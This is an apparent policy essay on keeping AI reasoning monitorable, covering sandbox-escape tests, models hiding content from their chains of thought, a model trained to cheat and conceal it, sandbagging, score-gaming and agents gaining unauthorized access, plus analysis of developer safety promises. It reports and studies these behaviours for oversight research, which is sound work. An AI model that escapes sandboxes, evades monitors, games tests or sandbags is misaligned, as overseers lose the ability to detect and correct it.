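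Instruction-following data can also have the opposite effect. METR (2026) trained open models on examples in which the reasoning followed instructions, such as ending with a particular phrase. The models then became meaningfully better at following different instructions about their reasoning in a separate test. The effect may depend on whether the instructions apply to the answer or to the reasoning. If so, a developer could make its models' reasoning more controllable just by including examples whose reasoning follows instructions, which is a real possibility when much of the training text comes from other models.

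### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The institute had expected a decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organizations to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible as it tested new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the institute's December announcement, found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

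*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how much planning a model could do silently in other kinds of work.

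In another test, the institute told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only models that had been told to do this, and gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach and do. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

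The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it got out undetected in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

The sandbox results are a reason to keep chains of thought useful. A developer that gives up readable reasoning will have to rely more on watching what its models do, and the newer models in this test were harder to catch that way. The results are not evidence that chains of thought have become less useful, because this monitor never saw the reasoning.

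Models may also behave differently because someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such remarks show that the reasoning was still informative, but they also make it harder to know whether the rest of it would have been the same if no one were reading.

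Some of the evidence was more reassuring. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the company's monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

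### Training models to be monitorable again

Developers may be able to reverse part of it. Anwar, Bakker and their colleagues did so by rewarding reasoning that helps predict what the model will do next. This increased the conditional mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much the reasoning helps a reader predict the output beyond what the prompt already tells them.

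To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt several times, with a new chain of thought each time, and then calculate how likely each answer is after each chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 0.98, divided by the length of the answer. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help a monitor predict the answer.

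The training concentrates on the least informative chains of reasoning, since the average could be high even if a few reveal nothing. It also penalizes the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. Without that penalty, the model could earn rewards by developing a private code that predicted its answers but that people couldn't understand.

No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor looks for. The researchers want to avoid teaching the model to hide its misbehavior, though they acknowledge that their method can't guarantee this. In the compression experiment, at least, the model's control over its reasoning did not increase meaningfully after they accounted for the length of the text.

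They also tried to repair a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Before the repair, the model cheated in 86% of cases, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, it cheated in 27% of cases, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all cases to about 17%. The share of honest work that the monitor wrongly flagged rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

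Without the penalty for changing what the reasoning meant, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of the honest work. A developer with millions of agent runs a day could hardly use a monitor with that many false alarms.

The improvement came partly from a change in behavior. Training of this kind can lead a model to admit what it is doing, or to switch to something it can describe openly. Either is welcome, but a developer can't tell from a drop in flags which has happened and will need to check separately.

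Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that their method improved monitorability in all three kinds of damaged model they tested. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models they had not damaged. These results are encouraging, but the researchers caused the damage themselves and knew what it was. They did not try to repair a frontier model that had become harder to monitor during ordinary development. The method also does not remove a model's ability to reason without writing. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), showed that a monitor may fail to extract information even when the written reasoning contains it.

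#### The rule that would forbid the repair

Using this method on a frontier model would break OpenAI's rule against training directly on the chain of thought, because the reward applies only to the reasoning tokens.

Korbak and colleagues anticipated this kind of conflict in 2025, when they warned against an unconditional commitment not to train the reasoning. But an exception for training that improves monitorability would be easy to abuse. Nearly any developer could say that its training made the reasoning clearer, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the reasoning was usefully clear or merely looked good. For now, the evidence for such training comes from experiments at a much smaller scale than that of the frontier models the rule protects, so the rule probably still prevents more harm than it causes.

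### Why a trend is harder to stop than a technique

A developer can promise never to feed a model's internal state back in as its next input. Its engineers know whether they have built such a model, and an auditor with access to the design can confirm it. Keeping that promise means giving up only what the technique would have added. But a developer can't promise to stop lowering perplexity without promising to stop improving the first stage of training. Preventing a decline in readability that comes with capability may therefore mean giving up a share of all future progress, which could raise the tax in the invented example from 3 to 8.

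The decline also makes cheating harder to spot. Suppose two developers release models whose monitorability scores have each dropped by ten points. One improved its initial training, and the other secretly ran its model's layers three times as often. The remaining companies could retaliate against both, which would punish a company that kept its word, or against neither, which would let the cheating go unpunished. Honest companies might then suspect one another, and in the repeated example suspicion alone could end the agreement.

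Redwood Research proposed comparing a model's unwritten reasoning with its overall ability, which could show which models depart from the trend set by earlier ones. It also wants companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and how many researchers they devote to less readable designs, which could warn rivals well before a release.

But a promise to stay on the trend would still allow monitorability to fall with every model. To stop the fall, a developer would have to hold a model back once monitorability reached some level, even though nobody had done anything wrong. That is much harder to explain to investors than turning down a forbidden technique, especially if the new model is better behaved. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), published the day after Astra came out, observed that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. A company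 can make a reasonable case for each such release and still end up with a model it can barely monitor.

### Developers outside the agreement

A promise kept by every leading American company would still not cover the rest of the industry. The six companies that signed the White House accord are all American. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them.

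A developer that never signed a promise can still weaken it. Suppose that cheaper, less readable models from outside reduce what each faithful member earns from 10 to 8 per quarter, and the other figures in the first version of the example stay the same. At a d of 0.9, the members have to discover a breach within about three quarters instead of eight. If faithful members earned only 6, they would lose nothing by cheating. The outside models only have to be good enough to take customers who care more about price than about monitoring.

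Chinese developers need to find faults in their systems as much as American companies do, so there is no particular reason to think they want unreadable models. But they face the same pressure to cut costs. Anwar, Bakker and their colleagues cite work by Moonshot AI's Kimi team when describing how shorter reasoning saves money, and their own experiments showed that shortening reasoning to save money can make models harder to monitor.

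Publishing a model's weights makes some kinds of cheating harder to hide. Anyone can work out an open-weight model's opaque serial depth from its design, as Sheffield and colleagues did. Outsiders would almost immediately catch a Chinese company that released an open model with opaque reasoning. They know less about the designs of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though they are more inclined to trust those companies' promises. Even published weights don't show whether the developer graded the model's reasoning during training.

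When a model's weights are open, the developer's promise may also no longer hold once others download the model. The programming model that concealed its cheating was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that researchers had trained, as an experiment, to evade a monitor. Alibaba had no part in that training and could not have prevented it. A company that runs an open model on its own computers also decides whether to monitor it, whatever the developer recommends.

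Governments and large customers could require monitorability results from any company that wants their business. This would reach foreign developers that sell through ordinary contracts, but not someone who downloads a model for free. For those models, governments would need an agreement with the developer's country that takes effect before publication, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. China and the United States could start with limits on model design, which each could check in the other's open models without sending inspectors. Checking limits on training would require access to company records, which neither government is likely to grant soon.

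## How earlier voluntary promises by AI developers have fared

AI developers made voluntary promises about their conduct long before anyone asked them to keep their models' reasoning readable. They made commitments to the White House in 2023 and more at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote their own rules about when to hold a model back. Developers have kept some of these promises at real sacrifice and rewritten others as they became harder to keep.

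### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually signed the eight White House commitments, which included testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what they could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero.

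These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it gets a zero. A company with mediocre safeguards can score well by describing them at length.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. This fits the view that a small group of leading developers can keep promises. But those companies also have the most staff to write safety documents, and the commitments are better suited to companies that train frontier models than to companies like Apple.

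The researchers put much of the blame on the commitments themselves. Nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public, and the wording was often too vague to show which steps would satisfy a commitment.

A dispute in spring 2025 shows how much the wording of these promises matters. The companies had promised a report on every "significant" new model they released to the public. Google published its safety test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, some people argued that Google had not broken its promise, because the commitment didn't require the report to come out with the model. They were right about the text, but for several weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model. OpenAI could similarly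 argue that GPT-4.1 wasn't "significant" enough to require a report.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

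By METR's count, 12 companies had published one by March 2025. xAI, one of the 12, had met the deadline only with a draft. It said a final version would follow within three months, but didn't publish it until August.

The companies had promised a particular document by a particular day, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline, but judging the contents was much harder. The signatories had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company set its own thresholds and could change them.

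### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped METR develop the idea, explains that one aim was to make companies build protections faster. Staff would have a strong reason to build them if their company couldn't train a more capable model until certain protections were ready.

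Anthropic's first changes to its policy were small. The original policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, disclosed other lapses, and judged that none of them had posed more than minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before building models at the current one.

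On May 14, 2025, Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its next security standard, which it first applied later that month. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but weakening the rule days before having to follow it invites suspicion.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

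Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more ambitious, and the policy says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. It loosened the promise because it expected competition to make the promise harmful, though it said this situation had not yet arisen.

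The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures match theirs.

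Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, when delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

The second case may offer some support to the view that a few developers can keep a shared promise. Anthropic is offering to restrain itself as long as the others do, much like the developers in the repeated example who keep paying until one stops. But Anthropic would have to know what its competitors are doing, and it admits it often won't have enough information to tell which case applies.

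The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. But under version 3.4, Anthropic only has to show the full reports to at least 200 employees, whereas almost all staff had previously been entitled to read them. The company cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth.

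*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. But it warns that other companies could use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right, because a promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little, and a company that publicly admits it can't keep a promise alone makes it easier for the next company to back out.

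### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly announced the adjustment, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

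Fortune (2025) reported a second change. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high" risk one after taking appropriate steps. This retreat was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule rated models after safeguards and the new one rates their capabilities before them. OpenAI also moved the risk of political manipulation from the framework to its terms of service. It said it made the revision because safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models improved.

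Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and for a "Critical" model it must also do so during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI suspected this on August 7, 2026, and confirmed it on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

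The rule led OpenAI to keep many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard, and to limit access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3.

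OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. A group of its leaders advises on this, senior management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders can't be sure who does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed.

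In the same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover more of the training process, but OpenAI announced it when the strictest part of the existing framework first applied to a real model.

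In 2025 Transformer quoted Ajeya Cotra's worry that if AI became very risky within a few years, companies wouldn't have time to prepare and would end up breaking their safety policies, at least in spirit. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly revised their policies in public instead, and given reasons. Revising a policy openly is more honest than breaking it secretly, but it protects the public no better if the new policy is weaker.

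### Slowing down

Both companies accepted expensive delays in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

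*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its scores. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and put them back only after fixing them.

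Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Only selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards. Ordinary customers get models with safeguards.

These steps are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides restraint, but most of them did not fulfill an earlier promise to slow down. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The companies paused after embarrassing incidents, and each decided how long its own pause would last. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent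 hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

#### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic's next delay was more predictable. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

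Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters). Anthropic has therefore accepted less than a quarter of the delay it thinks every company should face. This gives a rough idea of how much less a company will promise when its rivals aren't bound, though Anthropic calls its voluntary measures first steps. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

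In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good conduct can spread through competition. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a developer benefits from keeping a promise even when no rival has made the same one. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but doubts that it leads to adequate safety, and he worries that applicants may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks Anthropic makes short-term sacrifices for safety only some of the time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues, more pessimistically, that a company can find it hard to slow down alone even when doing so would serve its commercial interests.

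### Which promises lasted

The table compares some of these promises on the features that might explain how they fared.

| Promise | Precise? | Date? | Could outsiders check? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on significant new models (White House) | Partly | No | Yes | Low | Google late, OpenAI skipped one model |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Document yes, contents no | February 2025 | Yes | Low | 12 of 20 companies by March 2025 |
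| Test models every three months (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Only through Anthropic's own review | Moderate | Three days late, then changed to six months |
| Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Partly | No | Partly | Potentially very high | Replaced with plans and conditional commitments |
| Safeguard Critical models during development (OpenAI) | Partly | When a model reaches the level | Mostly no | High | Applied to Astra, with a rewrite under way |
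| Give outside evaluators employee-like access (Anthropic) | Partly | No | Yes, by the evaluators | Moderate | Begun within weeks |

Whether developers keep a promise seems to depend most on how easy it is to keep. Writing a framework takes a few employees some months, and most Seoul signatories managed it, although developers didn't publish every document that was easy to produce. The hardest promise on the list to keep was the one that could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, and Anthropic replaced it before it ever had to stop.

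Promising a public document by a set date makes failure easy to see but doesn't prevent it. Anyone who looked could see that OpenAI hadn't published a system card for GPT-4.1, and it still didn't publish one. Precision can even lead a company to weaken a promise sooner. Anthropic noticed that it was three days late only because it had promised a specific interval, whereas a company with a vaguer rule could have been months late without breaking it. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval.

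Outside scrutiny may matter more when outsiders can see inside the company. In September, Amodei (2026) promised embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices the next month. If Anthropic had let no one in, METR could have said so. No outsider was in a similar position to judge whether OpenAI had done enough to make Astra safe.

This evidence covers only six promises, four of them from two companies. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes its own lapses and logs every change. A company that discloses less might have a worse record that nobody can see. The periods are also short. Anthropic's rewritten policy is less than a year old, and nobody can yet say whether it will start its next training run in January with better safeguards or merely later. Some promises look sound only because companies haven't yet had to give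 anything up to keep them.

With those cautions, OpenAI's promise to report controllability resembles promises companies tend to keep, because it takes little effort and anyone can check each new system card to see whether OpenAI has kept it. Its promise to stop monitorability from falling below an unstated limit is more like the one Anthropic gave up. Keeping it could mean holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs, and OpenAI has already reserved the right to adjust other safety requirements in that situation.

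## What a promise should cover: model design, test results or disclosure

OpenAI has not said what its limit on lost monitorability will apply to. The limit could restrict how the company builds models, set a pass mark on a test, or require the company to publish its results. The choice depends on whether readable text is worth protecting, and OpenAI's employees disagree about that.

### Is readable text the right thing to protect?

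In September, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that reading chains of thought was always going to be too fragile to support long-term AI safety. He thought protecting them had been worthwhile, but he objected to making legibility a principle. He was sure any strategy built on legibility would eventually fail, and he didn't want people to take lasting reassurance from it.

An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agreed, speaking only for himself. He thinks developers must preserve monitorability by whatever means work. Every model already does some of its thinking in internal numbers, and each generation does more, so he sees the taboo on neuralese as a substitute for thought. He predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good in every respect as monitors that read its text.

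Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is useful now and nothing can replace it. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Shavit then pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far developers can rely on chains of thought.

Neel Nanda called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be "a major tragedy". His opinion is especially significant because he studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, and so might be expected to favor roon's alternative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that strong, working methods for reading a model's internals would arrive within a year. He added that such methods could become more useful than chain-of-thought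 monitoring merely because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value, which would not be encouraging.

Much of this dispute is about timing. Achiam is probably right that readable text won't be enough forever, but a developer has to monitor this year's models with the tools it has. A promise could satisfy both sides by lasting until another method catches as much misbehavior in the same tests. The Frontier Model Forum has advised developers to prefer readable designs until interpretability offers similar insight, but it didn't specify how to judge when it does.

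### Three kinds of promise

A design rule forbids certain kinds of model. It might ban feeding a model's internal state back in as its next input, or cap opaque serial depth. Engineers can tell whether a design complies before they train the model. The cap would have to be a fixed number, because if each model could have twice the depth of the one before, the limit would reach 32 times the original depth after five models.

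A results rule lets a company use a model only if the model can't get serious sabotage past the company's monitors. Schulz (2025) proposed a safety case that could serve as a template. The developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish measurements but sets no limit on the results. Redwood Research's proposal goes furthest, since it would also have each company publish a policy on model design. The company would say which designs it thinks could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that one of them was harmless, and how it plans to trade off performance against monitorability.

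### The case for judging by results

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed a rule based on test results in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, and Mikita Balesni argued for adding a rule on model design. Both had co-written the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

Hubinger thinks the most important argument in developers' risk reports is that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, because such tasks still require them to write out incriminating details. He objects to opaque reasoning and training on the chain of thought almost entirely because they could make sabotage easier to hide. People who defend these techniques mostly say that monitoring won't suffer. Hubinger argues that if they are right, they should be able to prove it in tests, so both sides ought to accept a rule based on test results.

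Under Hubinger's rule, developers would not use a model, even internally, unless it had failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without being detected by a monitor. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. Researchers would make a serious effort to bring out the model's ability to evade the monitor, because the test measures what the model can do, not what it would choose to do. He said that deciding how much effort is enough is probably the trickiest part.

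A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. As long as its monitors kept up, it would never have to permanently stop making its models more capable. If chains of thought stopped being useful for monitoring, the rule would push the company toward other monitoring methods, which should appeal to Achiam and roon.

Balesni tentatively preferred this rule to no commitment, and he liked that better monitoring could always allow a blocked company to proceed. But he doubted that a company with a model to sell would keep following the rule.

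#### Who wins the argument inside the company

By the time researchers run the tests, people have worked hard on the model and have several strong reasons to release it. Balesni expected them to dispute whether the researchers had pushed the model too hard and whether the tests resembled its real use. He thought the decision would always lean toward release. Retraining the model with a different design would be extremely expensive, so he expected companies to settle for a little extra training that "fixed" monitorability.

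The dispute would also come back with every model. Suppose a company's safety staff have a 90% chance of winning each time they ought to win. Their chance of winning all six of six such disputes is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A company would also argue over a design rule with each new model, but before it had spent much money on it.

Experience so far partly supports Balesni. OpenAI found a serious loss of monitorability in Astra after training it, but still released the model. Anthropic discarded part of a training run for Mythos Preview, but only three days of work. His worry about halfway repairs is also realistic. Anwar and colleagues recovered only part of the monitorability their compressed model had lost. A similar repair could lift a model just over a pass mark without restoring most of what a monitor used to see.

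Hubinger thought a company could more easily remove a new technique from its next model once it had clear evidence that the technique harmed monitoring. Without that evidence, safety staff would be asking colleagues to give up a promising idea because of a harm nobody had yet measured.

#### Harm that nobody thought to test for

Balesni's other objection was that tests cover only a few kinds of misbehavior that researchers already know to look for, while a chain of thought can also reveal something nobody expected. A company that judged a model only by its test scores would therefore overestimate its safety. He also mentioned an argument that opaque reasoning might make scheming more likely, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Hubinger's rule would not directly address that risk.

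Redwood Research's exercises with deliberately faulty models come closer to measuring this broader understanding. Auditors would have to explain what the model does wrong, what its motives are, when it misbehaves and which part of its training caused the behavior. This should be much harder if the model's chain of thought is unreadable. But Redwood Research says these exercises would take far more work than ordinary monitoring tests, and it is difficult to set a fair pass mark for an explanation.

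Balesni therefore also liked the idea of companies committing to disclosure, with an outside party approving the methods and the unredacted results. Researchers could then include tests that are informative but too unsettled to decide whether a company may use a model. He also expected less gaming, because a company wouldn't need any particular score.

#### When the evidence arrives

Balesni doubted that clear evidence would come in time. A new design might do little harm at first but make models' unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next.

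Suppose a model can solve four-minute problems without writing out its reasoning. Under the old design, that length would grow by half with each generation, to 6, 9 and then 13.5 minutes. Under a new design it doubles, to 8, 16 and then 32. After one generation the difference is two minutes, which could easily be an error in the test. By the third generation the difference is obvious, but the company has built three generations of models and much of its software around the new design. Nobody would have old-design models from those generations for comparison.

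He concluded that the best time to fight over opaque designs was while public concern was high and before companies had invested heavily in them. That reasoning is strongest for designs with no limit on hidden computation, where waiting for proof could be very harmful. For a small increase in depth, Hubinger's demand for evidence is more reasonable, since a ban might give up a useful improvement to prevent a negligible loss.

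Astra doesn't fit Balesni's scenario neatly. The time horizon for its unwritten mathematics rose more than eightfold in one generation, so the warning was immediate, but the evidence didn't settle the cause. Better initial training, repeated layers and overlap between the test and the training data could all have contributed. A company that wants to keep the repeated layers can therefore attribute the rise to better training or to the overlap.

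### How the rules compare

| | Design rule | Results rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High, if it bans a named technique or sets a numerical cap | Low, until developers agree on the tests and how hard to push the model | High, if it names the tests and settings |
| Ease of checking | Needs access to the design | Needs access to the model and the monitor, with new tests for each model | Anyone can see whether a figure appeared, but confirming it takes inside access |
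| Room for gaming | Calculating depth in a flattering way, or hiding reasoning in numbers that agents share | Pushing the model too gently, or testing a better monitor than the one in daily use | Choosing favorable tests, or publishing late |
| If monitorability falls through capability alone | No effect | The company must improve its monitoring or hold the model back | The public finds out |

A company could game even a numerical cap to some extent. Mathematicians can sometimes rearrange a calculation so that it reaches the same answer in fewer consecutive steps, which could let the company report a lower depth. Redwood Research would require the company to apply the same rearrangement to the open models it compares its own with.

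A results rule has a different gap, because a model could pass every test against a monitor that nobody switches on after the test. One commenter on Hubinger's post asked how anyone could still trust arguments about monitoring after recent incidents in which developers had failed to catch their models. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running during the Hugging Face attack. The rule would therefore also have to require companies to use the monitor they tested.

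Disclosure is easier to keep honest when every company uses the same tests. The code that Guan and colleagues released can filter out test cases in which random variation obscures the effect they are trying to measure. When companies share a filtering method, each has less freedom to choose which inconvenient cases to leave out.

The last row of the table may matter most. If OpenAI is right that smarter models will be harder to monitor, a company could follow a design rule perfectly for years and still lose the ability to monitor its models. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger's rule works partly as a cap on capability, because it limits how much a model can reason without writing its reasoning down unless monitoring improves equally fast. This makes it the only one of the three promises that addresses the whole problem, and the hardest to keep.

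Disclosure can at least help separate the causes. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic have released scores for how well their models predict text after initial training. If a new model could do much more without writing out its reasoning than its score suggested, outsiders would know to ask about its design.

### Applying the rules to Astra

#### A design rule

A complete ban on repeated layers would have ruled Astra out, if the reports about its design are correct, even though Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used the technique for only a portion of the model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a view that no company should take even a small step of this kind, so that developers never get used to sacrificing monitorability for performance.

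A cap of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, if Pachocki's comparison of the two models is right, though outsiders couldn't have confirmed it.

It isn't clear how much monitorability either version would have preserved. A ban might have limited how much Astra could do without writing, but according to OpenAI, it would have made little difference to the model's control over what it wrote.

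#### A results rule

Hubinger's rule would have applied before OpenAI's staff began using Astra. OpenAI already had a similar rule that required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted access. Those tests mainly measured how the model behaves, while Hubinger's would measure whether it could get away with behaving badly.

The published results would have supported arguments on both sides. OpenAI could have pointed to the sensitive monitor that caught nearly all of Astra's attempted sabotage and said the model passed. A critic could have pointed to the weaker results from the company's working system and to the sandbagging that went unnoticed. The critic would then have had to persuade OpenAI that underperforming on a safety test counts as serious sabotage. This is the kind of dispute Balesni predicted.

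Schulz's template would have been harder to satisfy. A monitor with full access always caught Astra doing hidden mathematics during a programming task, which is good evidence for the part about written reasoning. The evidence for the part about unwritten reasoning looks much weaker. Solving half-hour mathematics problems without writing out the reasoning isn't dangerous in itself, but OpenAI would have needed to show that Astra couldn't do anything dangerous just as easily.

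#### A disclosure rule

OpenAI's system card would have met much of a disclosure rule, because it covered monitorability, controllability and the institute's findings. But OpenAI would also have had to publish Astra's opaque serial depth. Under Redwood Research's version of the rule, which includes research prototypes, the public might have learned about the new design months before a newspaper did.

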